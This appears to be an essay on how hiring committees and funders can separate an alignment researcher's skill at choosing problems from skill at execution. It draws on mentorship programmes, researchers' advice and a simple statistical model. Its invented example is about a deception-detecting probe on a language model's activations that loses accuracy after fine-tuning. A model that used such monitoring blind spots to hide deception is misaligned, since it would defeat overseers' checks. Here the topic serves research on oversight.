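# Telling good choice of problems from skilled execution in a research record

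## What is being judged, and who needs to know

A research record consists of the papers, code, posts, proposals and dropped projects that an outsider can use to judge a researcher's past work. People who hire, fund or promote researchers read these records to guess what someone will do next. A strong record can come from two rather different abilities, problem selection and execution. Problem selection means deciding which question a project will answer, before anyone knows the result. Execution means turning a chosen question into a sound result by building, running, analysing and writing. A good paper needs both, but they can come from different people.

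Assessors in every science have to tell skill at choosing problems from skill at execution. The difficulty is especially common in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their builders and users intend, because many alignment researchers publish their first papers on questions a mentor thought of.

Within-project judgement is the ability to pick experiments and interpret results once somebody has chosen the problem. It falls between problem selection and execution. People tend to group it with execution because good execution constantly depends on it. They also group it with problem selection because both involve decisions with no obvious right answer.

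### An invented project, from question to paper

Suppose an AI company uses a probe to detect when its language model is lying. The probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text) and scores how likely each answer is to be deceptive. Every month the company fine-tunes the model, which means training it a little further. A mentor at a research fellowship suspects that the probe stops working after these updates and that nobody is checking. She proposes that a fellow study how much accuracy a deception probe loses when the model it reads goes through ordinary fine-tuning.

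That was problem selection, and the mentor did it. She passed over other questions about probes, such as how to build a more accurate one. She estimated that a fellow could get an answer in ten weeks. She also saw that either answer would be useful, since a small loss would let the company keep its probe and a large one would mean it should stop trusting the scores.

When settling the details, the fellow picks a model whose parameters anyone can download, because he needs its activations, and decides to collect 2,000 questions with an honest and a deceptive answer to each. These choices are within-project judgement. Choosing whether to fine-tune on ordinary customer-service data or on data that an attacker designed to blind the probe is problem selection, and the mentor had already made that choice by specifying ordinary data. A workable rule is that a decision belongs to problem selection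 if deciding the other way would make the paper answer a different question, and to within-project judgement or execution if the paper would answer the same question better or worse.

The next three weeks are execution. A coding agent writes most of the software. The fellow reads it, finds that the labels are off by one row, fixes that and reruns everything with five random seeds. He measures the probe by the chance that it scores a random deceptive answer above a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The figure falls from 0.95 to 0.71 during fine-tuning.

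Many people would write the paper at this point, but the fellow notices that fine-tuning may have either erased the information about deception from the activations or moved it somewhere the old probe cannot detect it. He trains a new probe on the fine-tuned model, which should also do badly if the information is gone. It scores 0.94. He worries that it has only learned to spot long answers, so he repeats the test on answers of equal length and gets 0.93. This is within-project judgement again, and it changes the practical advice. The company should refit its probe after each update rather than abandon it.

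In week seven the fellow has an idea that had not occurred to the mentor. Labelled answers are expensive, so he wants to find out whether the company could detect that a probe has drifted without collecting new ones. He argues for pursuing this instead of the planned second half of the project, a repeat on three more models, and the mentor agrees. The fellow has now done some problem selection himself, in the middle of a project that somebody else chose. Writing up is mostly execution, but wording the claims takes some judgement because he has tested only one model.

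The finished paper has a timely question, a clean experiment and a second idea that may be better than the first. A reader who admires it could mistakenly credit everything to the first author, or credit every idea to the mentor because of her reputation. The abstract doesn't show who contributed what.

### The trouble with "taste"

Researchers often call the ability to choose good problems "taste". In *Research taste*, Rowe uses the word in roughly this way, saying that skill makes people better at things they have already decided to do, while taste shapes those decisions, above all about which problems, collaborators and opportunities to pursue. The fellow's fresh probe does not fit easily into either category, because thinking of it took more than technical skill but he was not choosing a problem. *A model of research skill* describes a broader ability. It credits senior researchers with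 a better sense of which questions are important and better judgement about which approaches will work.

Either usage is fine as long as nobody switches between them. A colleague who watched the fellow design the fresh-probe test might tell a hiring committee that he has excellent taste, and the committee might conclude that he could set a team's direction. That conclusion is about choosing questions, but the colleague saw him choose an experiment. Someone may well be good at one and not the other, because people get much more practice at choosing experiments. The fellow learned within a day or so whether his fresh probe was a good idea, whereas it could take a year to find out whether the mentor's question deserved ten weeks. After two years in research, somebody may have made hundreds of the small decisions and three of the large ones. It is safer to use "research taste" for open-ended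 judgements in general and "problem selection" for choosing questions.

The physicist Michael Nielsen, who has written about how research is done, distinguishes problem-solvers, who work intensively on well-posed technical problems, from problem-creators, whose papers may be technically simple but ask an interesting new question. He calls both types idealisations and thinks every researcher shows both styles to some extent.

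Skilled execution is no less valuable than good choice of problems. Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind, wrote in a February 2025 post that a lot of "simple" or "obvious" work would significantly improve safety, provided that somebody foresees the need for it and then does it well. He calls such projects roofshots, in contrast to moonshots, and expects a steady run of them to achieve more than a moonshot would. He separately claims that his team can do a better job than most other groups, and points to its work on grokking, in which a neural network suddenly learns to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. Many groups tried to explain grokking, and Shah thinks his team's explanation is the best. He is hardly a neutral judge, but if he is right, the choice of question can't account for the difference, since all the groups had the same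 one.

### Where alignment researchers get their questions

Fellowships seem to be the default way into AI safety, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of the field's hiring needs. The review projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish a fellowship in 2026. MATS, one of the more prestigious programs, places fellows with mentors in Berkeley and London, and its *Summer 2026* page announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Mentors run "streams", each built around a research agenda, which is a connected set of questions with a reason for pursuing them.

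How much a fellow gets to choose depends on the stream, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page. The mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks choose the problem but leave fellows much of the judgement within the project: "We will assign the project direction; scholars will have significant tactical freedom." In the stream run by researchers from the AI company Anthropic, fellows hear project pitches, spend about a week trying projects out, and then submit their preferences. Whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor and the main decision-maker on its milestones, although fellows may pitch projects too. A biosecurity mentor offers wide latitude, including for ideas the mentor has never considered, as long as mentor and fellow agree that the project is useful and viable. Two fellows from one cohort can therefore leave with equally good papers when only one of them came up with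 the question. The same page describes every fellow's work as an "independent research project", so an assessor who sees that phrase on a CV learns almost nothing about who chose the question.

Anthropic also runs a four-month fellows programme. Mentors pitch ideas there too, and fellows choose among them and shape the ones they pick. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from it. Choosing among pitched ideas involves some problem selection, since a fellow can choose badly, but it is much easier than coming up with the ideas.

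Company teams give researchers more choice of problems than one might expect. Shah wrote in the same 2025 post that he generally doesn't assign people to topics. Team members choose their own projects if they can convince him that the project has a decent theory of change (an account of how the result would reduce risk) and can find enough collaborators. He guessed that his own views drive about half of the team's priorities, though he called the number completely made up. People on the part of the team that deals with Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are assigned topics somewhat more often. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, add that the team wants its work to contribute to one overarching approach made up of many bets. A paper from such a team therefore usually reflects a choice of problem that its author negotiated within limits.

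The team also gives research questions to outsiders. In the year before the 2025 post, its members supervised about 50 outside researchers, who produced about 25 papers. Farquhar and Shah explain that the team often has project ideas that gain little from being done inside a frontier lab, so outsiders may as well pursue them. A junior author on one of those papers could easily be answering a question that came from inside the company.

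Independent researchers on grants have the most freedom. The Long-Term Future Fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, many of them small and speculative, at an average of roughly $42,000. It is now closing, and EA Funds has launched a Transformative AI Fund with an overlapping scope, which takes applications from anyone, partly to find projects that nobody thought to ask for. Other funders publish the questions they want answered. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* came with a list of research areas and a plan to spend roughly $40 million in five months, so a grantee may also be working on a suggested question. Even a researcher without a mentor can have chosen little. Olah remarks in *Research Taste Exercises* that many people start on a problem more through circumstance than through a considered decision.

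Starting on someone else's question is fine. A newcomer with ten weeks will probably learn more from a mentor's good question than from a poor one of their own. But their first paper, or even their first three, may then contain very little evidence about whether they choose problems well.

### Three assessors and their mistakes

How much that gap matters depends on who is reading the record.

A team lead hiring for an existing agenda already has questions and needs people who can answer them. In *AI safety technical research*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours distinguishes research leads, who propose projects and set direction, from contributors, who carry the research out. For empirical work, it says leads need stronger research taste and theoretical understanding, while contributors need to be very good at programming. Arthur Conmy, a MATS mentor, explains the hiring logic by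 saying that he enjoys being involved in projects and finds it somewhat easier to steer one than to teach somebody from scratch how to execute fast. What counts as fast execution has changed. Farquhar and Shah say they care mostly about how productive an engineer will be with strong coding agents, and they allow such agents in all their engineering interviews.

A lead who mistakes problem selection for execution hires someone who posed a striking question but whose co-author made the experiments work. The agenda then stalls for months while senior people repair the results. The opposite mistake is to turn down the fellow with the probes because his mentor supplied the question, and lose someone who would have done this job well. That loss is easy to miss, because rejected candidates do their good work elsewhere. It can still be serious. Shah wrote in a 2025 post that people were by far his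 team's biggest bottleneck. Leads can also misread the word "independent". *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that employers, short of senior staff to supervise newcomers, select for the ability to work independently. For most such jobs, that should mean getting from a question to a sound result without constant help, which takes judgement within a project but doesn't require a new agenda.

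A funder backing an independent researcher is in a different position, because the researcher may have no lead to supply the next question. If the funder takes a run of well-executed fellowship papers as proof of good problem selection, the result is likely to be a year of careful work on a question that matters to nobody, or on another variation of the former mentor's question. If the funder takes a fascinating proposal as proof of execution, the year may produce nothing beyond the proposal. The size of the grant limits the financial loss. The Transformative AI Fund expects its grants to typically fall below $150,000, while the Alignment Project, an international fund supported by the UK AI Security Institute and others, offers up to £1 million.

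EA Funds expects most of its early-stage grants to return little or nothing and counts on an occasional great success to make up for the rest. If that expectation is right, wrongly rejecting one person who is unusually good at choosing problems but has a thin, untidy list of results could be a worse mistake for this kind of funder than making several disappointing grants. A funder can also sometimes compensate for weak execution by paying for an engineer or a collaborator. Poor problem selection is harder to fix without having someone else choose the problems.

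The stakes are highest for whoever chooses the head of a new group, because everyone in the group will work on the head's questions. If a group of eight promotes its best executor, and that person has only ever worked on questions from others, two years of work, or sixteen researcher-years, may go into sound answers to unimportant questions. The mistake is slow to surface because the group keeps publishing papers that pass review. Boards may also feel pressure to appoint someone quickly. EA Funds argues that the field has too few organisations and that good founders are hard to find, though *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no systematic data on whether leaders and founders are in short supply. A board in a hurry will be inclined to choose the candidate with the most publications.

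A head who chooses problems well but executes poorly does a different kind of damage. They may promise a result in three months that needs a year, or fail to notice that a junior colleague's probe is actually measuring the length of answers. A strong deputy can cover for much of this if the head knows to listen. Running a group also takes hiring and management skills, and a list of papers is little evidence of those.

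## How practising researchers describe the difference

Researchers who write about choosing problems are mostly advising younger colleagues, and they draw on their own careers and on the people they have supervised. Few write for assessors, but their advice rests on beliefs about two things an assessor needs to know: how people develop the abilities to choose problems and to carry out research well, and whether developing one ability also develops the other.

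### Why judgement about problems grows slowly

Neel Nanda gives the fullest recent account. He works at Google DeepMind on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its outputs. *How I Think About My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025) is the first in a series of posts that later discusses taste at length. Nanda uses "taste" to mean judgement in any open-ended decision, whereas Olah uses it only for choosing problems.

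On this view, taste matters throughout a project. Researchers need it during exploration to decide which odd results to pursue. When they test a hypothesis, they need it to design an experiment that separates two explanations. When they write up their findings, they need it to choose the few claims that deserve the reader's attention. Nanda says that when he has a beautiful hypothesis that might be wrong, he notices a sense of instability, tries to locate its source, and designs an experiment to test it.

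Nanda breaks taste down into four ingredients. Intuition is the quick feeling that an idea is promising or likely to waste time. A conceptual framework is explicit knowledge of the field, such as what a given technique can and cannot reveal. The strategic picture covers which questions are open, what people have already tried and what would count as a contribution. Conviction keeps a researcher going through setbacks, but Nanda warns that people generally acquire it long before their intuitions are correct. So a candidate's passion for their own agenda is some evidence that they will persist with it, but very little that the agenda is good.

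Nanda compares a researcher's intuition to a neural network in training, which starts out poor and improves with data. Problem selection improves slowest because feedback on a choice of project comes only after months or years, while feedback on an experiment comes within hours or days. Mentors speed up this learning by supplying something like labelled examples. Nanda suggests predicting a mentor's answer before asking for it, then studying the wrong predictions. He considers it normal for newcomers to rely on a mentor or an established direction, and advises them to master the skills with quick feedback first.

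If he is right, good experimental judgement is some evidence of good problem selection, but only weak evidence. Nanda chose his broad definition partly because he thinks good judgement is a fairly general skill, so improving one part of it often helps with the rest. The conceptual framework is the clearest example. The fellow who thought of training a fresh probe evidently understands what a probe can show, which would also keep him from proposing a project whose question no probe could answer. An assessor can therefore be somewhat more confident that he would pick feasible questions. Whether he would pick important ones depends much more on the strategic picture, and designing experiments gives him little practice at that.

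Mentoring complicates this distinction. A mentor can react to ten ideas in an hour, much faster than anyone could try them, but the reactions are guesses about how the ideas would turn out. A fellow who has become good at predicting the mentor's reactions may also have picked up the mentor's blind spots.

Nanda is reporting his experience and has not measured how fast anyone learns. He wrote mainly for people in interpretability and is less sure that a deep conceptual framework matters as much in other fields. He also thinks taste often transfers badly between fields and can come with counterproductive habits. So a senior scientist's well-chosen problems in, say, computer vision should count for less in alignment than the length of the record suggests.

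### Importance, difficulty and borrowed goals

Richard Hamming, a mathematician who had spent most of his career at Bell Labs, gave the best-known advice on choosing problems in a 1986 talk called "You and Your Research". He said that most great scientists keep ten to twenty important problems in mind and look for an attack on them. Time travel would have enormous consequences, but Hamming did not count it as an important problem because nobody had a reasonable way to start on it. By that standard, choosing a problem well depends partly on timing, and a question that was hopeless one year may be an excellent choice two years later if a new tool makes it answerable. An assessor therefore has to consider whether the researcher had a reasonable way to start on the problem, as well as whether it mattered.

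People who choose problems well may also be harder to spot. Nielsen (2004), in *Principles of Effective Research*, thinks problem-solvers are more common than problem-creators partly because the profession rewards them more readily. Colleagues can see at once that someone has solved a hard problem, but they may need years to see that a technically simple paper has opened a new line of enquiry. Nielsen also thinks most people overrate difficulty as a sign of importance, and he prefers to ask what a piece of work makes possible. His example is the scanning tunnelling microscope. The basic idea had been around for years before anyone seriously tried to build one, and its inventors did so with very little money.

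This suggests that an assessor who is impressed by how hard a project was is mostly admiring execution. Simplicity is not a sign of good problem selection either, since many simple papers are minor. The evidence in favour of a problem-creator is that other people could do something new afterwards, and it is too early to see that for a recent paper.

In Nielsen's description, problem-solvers also choose their problems. They search until they find one that is well posed, solvable with the tools they have, and interesting and difficult enough to be worth the effort. Each choice in their records may therefore reflect what the researcher could already do more than what the field needed. Nielsen recommends that beginners work mainly on small, tractable problems, so a junior researcher with a list of modest questions may have been following good advice, and the list is poor evidence of what they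 would choose with more freedom.

In *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman (2020) tells newcomers that choosing the right problems matters even more than raw technical skill. He thinks that when exceptionally smart, hard-working people fail to do great research, the main reason is that they work on unimportant problems. He describes two ways of deciding what to do next. In idea-driven research, someone reads a paper on how to do a thing and thinks of a way to do it better. In goal-driven research, they pick something they want an AI system to be able to do for the first time and solve the problems that stand in the way. He recommends the goal-driven approach for most people, because researchers all over the world are reading the same papers and having similar ideas.

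Schulman says there is no shame in working on other people's suggestions. He thinks ideas are easy to come by, and that the skill lies in deciding which one to work on and executing it well. On this view, choosing well among the projects a mentor pitches is a much larger part of problem selection than thinking up projects.

Schulman's own doctorate shows why it can be hard to say who chose a problem. For the first half, his adviser, Pieter Abbeel, set the lab's goal of getting robots to handle objects that bend, such as rope and cloth. Schulman chose the approach, which was to have the robot learn from human demonstrations, starting with tying knots in rope. The project's most influential work came from working out efficient paths for the robot to move along, a subproblem that nobody had chosen in advance.

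In the second half, Schulman set his own goal of getting a simulated robot to learn to run from scratch by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward). While he was getting his first results, DeepMind showed a system that had learned to play Atari games with Q-learning, and many researchers rushed to improve it. Schulman had already looked at Q-learning and concluded that it did not suit locomotion, so he stayed with another family of methods, policy gradients. These led to PPO, now one of his best-known pieces of work. This is better evidence of his judgement than the knots are, because he turned down a fashionable alternative for a stated reason. But he is describing his own success. Some other students presumably stuck to an unfashionable method for equally good reasons and got nowhere, and they are less likely to write guides.

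### What employers asked for in 2024

Alignment organisations have their own vocabulary for these differences, and much of it comes from MATS. In the winter and spring of 2024, its staff interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts, for 30 minutes to two hours each. Kidd's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* presents the results using three archetypes.

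Connectors link theory to experiments. They can run experiments, but they decide which ones matter by reasoning from their own high-level ideas. The examples were Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner. Iterators are strong experimenters who get feedback quickly and act on it. Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, was the main example, along with Nanda, Olah and Dan Hendrycks. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but are at their best managing people and projects or communicating. No individual was given as an example of an Amplifier, though Kidd put most of the MATS staff in that group.

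The archetypes describe how people reach their decisions more than how good the decisions are, so "Connector" and "Iterator" should not be read as labels for good problem selection and good execution. The examples of Iterators include Olah and Nanda, whose advice on choosing problems other researchers read. Kidd says that Iterators can develop robust taste through experiments and conversation. Early on they may work on something because they have heard it is useful, and later they become more discerning. Kidd adds that experienced researchers often do not fit neatly into any archetype. An assessor who reads in a reference that someone is "a classic Iterator" should ask which stage the writer means.

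The interviewees wanted different people depending on where they worked:

- Safety teams at the largest AI companies most wanted experienced Iterators, and then Amplifiers. They had a backlog of experiments to run, plus questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments.
- Technical organisations with fewer than ten staff wanted Iterators, and then machine-learning engineers. Most had grown up around the vision of one Connector and had little use for another.
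- Technical organisations with ten to thirty staff put Amplifiers first, because they needed people to manage projects and colleagues.
- Funders of independent researchers preferred proposals in a few established directions to a crowd of speculative new agendas. The interviewers inferred that these funders wanted people to work as Iterators.

Academics also mostly wanted Iterators, but valued Connectors more than the companies and small organisations did. Few organisations showed much interest in hiring Connectors, although most would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a strong record of influential ideas. One of the interviewers said that many interviewees asked for something like fifty more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors.

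One commenter compared asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many CEOs it wants. This seems right, and the finding about small organisations illustrates it, because an organisation that exists to pursue its founder's idea has already filled the post. The interviewers replied that they had deliberately said little about who should found new organisations. They therefore measured vacancies at existing organisations. The low demand for Connectors in 2024 does not show that the field had enough good questions, and it is a poor guide for a funder looking for someone to start a new line of work.

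A commenter from Anthropic's interpretability team objected that the team's most important opening at the time was for managers, and that research engineers mattered more than the archetypes suggested. The commenter wrote that *Scaling Monosemanticity*, one of the team's recent papers, would have been impossible without engineers solving very hard problems. The interviewers answered that research engineers are a kind of Iterator. This makes the label less useful to an assessor, because it now covers both someone who builds the software an experiment needs and someone who decides which experiment comes next. The second job takes much more within-project judgement.

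These interviews are now a historical record of what organisations wanted in early 2024. Interviewees disagreed at the time about what the field would need later, and MATS returned to the question in late 2025, asking 23 people.

### Is alignment short of ideas or of people to carry them out?

How much weight an assessor gives to each ability should depend on which one the field lacks, and alignment researchers disagree about that. Perez set out one side in a 2024 interview, *How I select alignment research projects*. Sometimes he works top-down, starting with a problem he wants to solve and looking for an approach. Sometimes he works bottom-up, noticing that a technique seems to be working or a model is doing something interesting, then following it while he works out which problem it might help with. He thinks alignment researchers underrate bottom-up work.

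A bottom-up project can begin with a few messages to a model. Perez, for instance, knew that people cared whether models can tell when they are being tested. He had not ranked this as the field's top priority, but he had an idea for some questions, tried them and got an interesting result. After about a day of experiments, he writes up what he found and why it might matter, sends the document to people inside and outside Anthropic, and uses their reactions to decide whether to continue. The most useful comment is often that the project would not matter much even if it succeeded.

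Perez is wary of any project whose experiments take more than a day each, because he can't run one overnight and learn from it in the morning. He also sees a month of preparation before the first result as a warning sign, though some ideas deserve it. He keeps alternatives in mind so that he can drop a project that is progressing too slowly. For example, he once decided to have a language model write the test questions he had been ordering from contractors. He had it working within a weekend and gave up his main project for it. Schulman gives nearly the opposite warning, that switching problems too often is a more common mistake than switching too rarely. The difference may come from how long it takes to test a new idea. Perez could test his in two days, and Schulman makes an exception for ideas that are quick to try and have a large potential upside.

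Perez does not recommend the pure bottom-up method to juniors unless a mentor gives them a good direction or checks the one they have. He also doubts that his own instincts about alignment are especially strong, and says it helps that his colleagues at Anthropic are naturally drawn to certain problems. Schulman similarly thinks influential work clusters in a few groups because they have more expertise and perspective in one place, not because their members are dramatically smarter. If Perez and Schulman are right, a record from a strong group may overstate how well its author would choose problems alone, which matters a lot to a funder whose grantee is about to leave such a group.

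A commenter on the interview scathingly described Perez's method as working forward from whatever seems quick and easy and paying attention to what other people talk about. The commenter argued that this leads to mediocre projects, which reliably produce publications but make almost no difference because someone else would soon have done something similar. Schulman gives much the same warning about idea-driven research. The commenter was judging the method from its description, though, and did not check Perez's projects.

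Perez replied that he also values the top-down approach and has used it. But he believes at least some promising agendas get too little good work, and that one person who executes quickly and well can, for instance, double the amount of good work on a given agenda. He added that anyone who thinks the existing agendas are poor, or already have more people than they deserve, should ignore his advice. He suspects the disagreement is partly about whether progress depends more on new ideas and agendas or on execution.

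This disagreement changes what an assessor should look for. If Perez is right, a researcher with three fast, sound papers on other people's questions is a very good hire and needs only fairly modest skill at choosing problems. They have to recognise an area that informed people care about, find a small first experiment, and stop when it disappoints. If the commenter is right, the same three papers count for little, because they would have appeared anyway. An assessor can test this on individual papers by estimating how long the field would have waited for the result without this author, and how much worse another researcher's version might have been. The estimate will often be uncertain, but it is easier to defend than a general opinion about what alignment needs.

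Andy Jones made the case for execution before Perez's interview. In *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021), he reported that a shortage of great engineers was limiting safety work at Anthropic, where he worked, and that several other organisations felt the same. He thought this was because GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before, had made alignment experiments possible, but running them took hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of custom software, which few people in the field had prepared for. His test for applicants was whether, with a few weeks' work, they could add a feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in one.

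Jones was recruiting, so he had a reason to stress the shortage, but he knew first-hand what his colleagues did. He also said that Anthropic drew no hard line between researchers and engineers, and that the GPT-3 paper's first two authors were both engineers. A job title is therefore poor evidence of who supplied the ideas. Although Jones was looking for pure engineering skill, he also wanted some sign of judgement about what the work was for. He privately added a second half to his test, in which he asked people for their thoughts on AI and the future and looked for a nuanced answer.

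Jones's test of whether someone can write a difficult patch by hand is less informative than it was in 2021, now that teams like Farquhar and Shah's hire engineers to work with coding agents. Agents make experiments easier to run. They may also make it easier to produce a lot of competent work on a question that wasn't worth studying, in which case problem selection would matter more than Jones's argument implies.

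Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about alignment, is far more pessimistic about hiring for proven ability. *What alignment-relevant abilities might Terence Tao lack?*, a forum post named after the celebrated mathematician, quotes a passage from Yudkowsky's essay "AGI Ruin" about people who have shown brilliance in fields where everyone can quickly tell good results from bad. Yudkowsky doubts they would do great alignment work even if paid $5 million each, and he gives three reasons. They might not do as well without quick feedback. They chose a field where others would recognise their talent, even if humanity needed it more somewhere else. And whatever alignment requires is rare, so they probably lack it.

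Yudkowsky's first reason is close to Nanda's account, since both think people learn less from slow feedback than from fast feedback. Nanda concludes that learning to select problems takes years and a good mentor. Yudkowsky seems to doubt that many people would learn to do it at all. The forum post addresses this question by imagining a motivated 20-year-old Tao with Yudkowsky among his mentors. Its author distinguishes the ability to come up with ideas from the ability to check them, and recalls Yudkowsky saying that the second is what is broken. The post is about worlds where alignment is very hard and probably needs a new kind of AI, and the argument is weaker in other worlds. An engineer who joins a team like Perez's will get plenty of feedback within a day, though not on whether the project reduces any danger.

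The passage also begins with what such people might not be able to do and ends with the claim that they cannot tell good alignment work from bad. It cites no one who tried, and some probably can. The second reason is interesting to an assessor because it treats the choice of a field as problem selection. That is fair for someone who changed fields at forty with several options, but many mathematicians chose mathematics as teenagers, and it would be harsh to hold that against them.

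An assessor who takes Yudkowsky seriously would treat olympiad medals and famous theorems as evidence of execution, and would check separately whether the candidate can tell good alignment research from bad. The assessor must also be able to tell the difference. If the whole field is as bad at checking ideas as Yudkowsky believes, a hiring committee may approve of candidates who share its mistakes.

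### Dividing the credit

When Perez replied to his critic, he recommended a blog post by the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers on how to share credit between people who have ideas and people who make them work. The question mattered to Dettmers personally because, when he was a master's student, his adviser scolded him in class for writing a history of deep learning that gave credit for implementation. The adviser thought that only the first person to publish an idea deserved credit.

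Dettmers imagines someone who has had every idea in deep learning but cannot communicate or write code, and concludes that this person deserves no credit, since nobody could know about the ideas. He then adds a second person, who has no ideas but can explain the first person's to the world, and a third, who can turn them into working programs. None of the three achieves anything without the others, so he gives each a third of the credit. If one person has the ideas while a thousand communicate them and a thousand implement them, all equally well, the first still gets a third and each of the others gets one three-thousandth.

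Critics pointed out that science honours Einstein for relativity and not the people who explain it well. Dettmers answered that he was dividing credit for an idea's impact, not for its discovery. A genius who writes down every idea, then locks the notebook away, deserves to be called the discoverer but has had almost no impact.

The equal thirds depend on how easily one person could replace another. One reader suggested using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each person with the average difference they make on joining a project, taken over every possible order of joining. Suppose a project needs one person with the idea and one engineer, and two equally good engineers are available. Leaving communication aside, Dettmers's method gives half the credit to the person with the idea and a quarter to each engineer. Under the Shapley value, the person with the idea gets two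 thirds and each engineer gets a sixth, because either engineer could have done the job without the other. With nine such engineers, the person with the idea would get nine tenths.

Either method helps answer Perez's question of where an extra person would make the most difference. If alignment has many good ideas and few people who can carry them out, those few should get most of the credit for the results, and a lead who needs results soon should hire more of them. But credit is a poor measure of ability. When more engineers join the field, the person with the idea gets a larger share of the credit without having become any better at choosing problems. A fellow might deserve most of the credit for a paper because nobody else could have got the experiment to work, and the assessor would still not know what problem he would choose next.

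## What kind of evidence can separate the two

An assessor can learn how well someone chooses problems only by comparing projects that one person chose and another carried out. A simple model shows why, and roughly how many projects the assessor needs to compare.

### Ana and Ben

Suppose a panel scores every finished project by how useful it was, and each score is the sum of three parts:

score = chooser's contribution + executor's contribution + luck

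Luck covers whatever neither person controlled, such as a rival group publishing first. The executor's contribution covers everything done after someone has chosen the question, including judgements made during the project.

Suppose a researcher, Ana, has only worked on problems she chose herself, and her work scores 8 points, ignoring luck. Her choice of problems could be worth 6 points and her execution 2, or the other way round, and her record would look the same. Forty such papers would average out the luck and give a very precise total, but they still wouldn't show how to divide it. The same problem arises for a fellow who has only carried out one mentor's ideas, except that the total combines the mentor's choice of problems with the fellow's execution.

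Now suppose Ana also carries out a problem that a colleague, Ben, chose, and Ben carries out one of his own.

| | Ana executes | Ben executes |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's problem | 8 | not tried |
| Ben's problem | 5 | 6 |

Ana executed both projects in the left-hand column, so her execution cancels out when the assessor subtracts one score from the other. The remaining 3 points are her advantage over Ben in choosing problems. Ben chose both problems in the bottom row, so the 1-point difference between those scores is his advantage in execution. If the model is right, Ben would score 9 on a problem Ana chose, higher than either has scored so far, so a lead who could hire both should have Ben work on problems that Ana chooses.

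The method gives only differences between people. If everyone's choice of problems were worth one point more and everyone's execution one point less, every score would stay the same. So a board can learn from the table that Ana chooses problems better than Ben, but not whether she chooses well by the standards of the field.

With only one project in each box, luck makes even the comparison with Ben unreliable. Suppose luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points per project, so that about two thirds of projects land within 2 points of what the people involved deserved. The difference between two projects includes the luck of both, so its standard deviation is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. That is almost as large as the observed lead of 3 and much larger than the lead of 1. Even if the true differences are 3 and 1, a comparison of single projects would make Ana look like the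 worse chooser about one time in seven, and Ben like the worse executor more than one time in three.

With *n* projects in each box, the standard error of each difference is √(8/*n*), which is 1 with eight projects per box, or 24 in total. Ana's advantage in choosing is then 3, give or take about 2, which is convincing. Ben's advantage in execution is 1, give or take about 2, so he might still be the worse executor. Showing that his advantage is clearly above zero would take about 32 projects per box. Very few alignment researchers have 24 papers, let alone 24 in this pattern, although a fellow who changes mentors produces a small part of that pattern.

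Both differences also depend on Ana's work on Ben's problems. If she was unlucky there, her choice of problems and his execution will both look better than they are. Having Ben carry out eight of Ana's problems would reduce this dependence and cut the standard error of each difference to about 0.7. It would also give the assessor some way to check whether the contributions are additive.

### When the parts don't add

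The effects of choice and execution may not add up, because people tend to choose problems that suit them. Nielsen's problem-solvers do this on purpose. Suppose Ana and Ben each score an extra point on their own problems because the problem fits what they know. Then Ana's true advantage in choosing is 2 rather than 3, and the two of them execute equally well, but the three scores in the table stay the same. Filling in the empty box would reveal the mistake, because Ben would score 7 on Ana's problem instead of 9.

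Experiments on AI systems give a real example of an empty box. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models propose ways to improve the training of other language models, then had a model write the code and run the experiments. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas for improving a reinforcement-learning method produced a valid result 84% of the time when Sonnet carried them out, but only 42% of the time when GPT-5 did. On a second task, speeding up the training of a small model, the figures were 90% and 78%. Sonnet's ideas may have suited Sonnet, or GPT-5 may have been a worse executor, since it also completed fewer of its own ideas than Sonnet did of its own. Running GPT-5's ideas through Sonnet would help to tell these explanations apart, but that box is empty because the comparison across idea-makers used GPT-5 as the executor throughout.

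Another difficulty is that Ben may keep his best ideas for himself and give Ana a leftover. Her 5 would then be low for a reason unrelated to her execution or to the problems he normally chooses. Assigning problems at random avoids this, but mentors and fellows almost never do it.

Adding the two contributions may also be wrong. The additive model still gives a brilliant question most of its points when a bug ruins the experiment, even though the project might then be worth nothing. Multiplying the contributions would be more realistic in such cases, but an assessor who sees only the product would have the same trouble separating them, because taking logarithms turns the product back into a sum.

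### Why a long citation record doesn't help

Over a hundred papers, a scientist's luck has many chances to even out. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) used long careers to separate luck from a lasting personal factor. Its main results come from 2,887 physicists whose publications each spanned at least 20 years. The study measured a paper's impact by the number of citations it had after ten years. A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers, from the first to the last.

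Sinatra and colleagues first tried a model in which every paper's impact is a random draw from the same distribution, so that physicists differ only in how many papers they write. This failed. People with one very highly cited paper also tended to have well-cited other papers, more so than chance would produce. They therefore gave each scientist *i* a constant, Q:

impact of a paper = Qᵢ × *p*

Here *p* is the project's potential, drawn at random from a distribution that is the same for everybody. Taking logarithms gives log impact = log Qᵢ + log *p*. *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) points out that this has the form of classical test theory, where a measurement is a true score plus an error.

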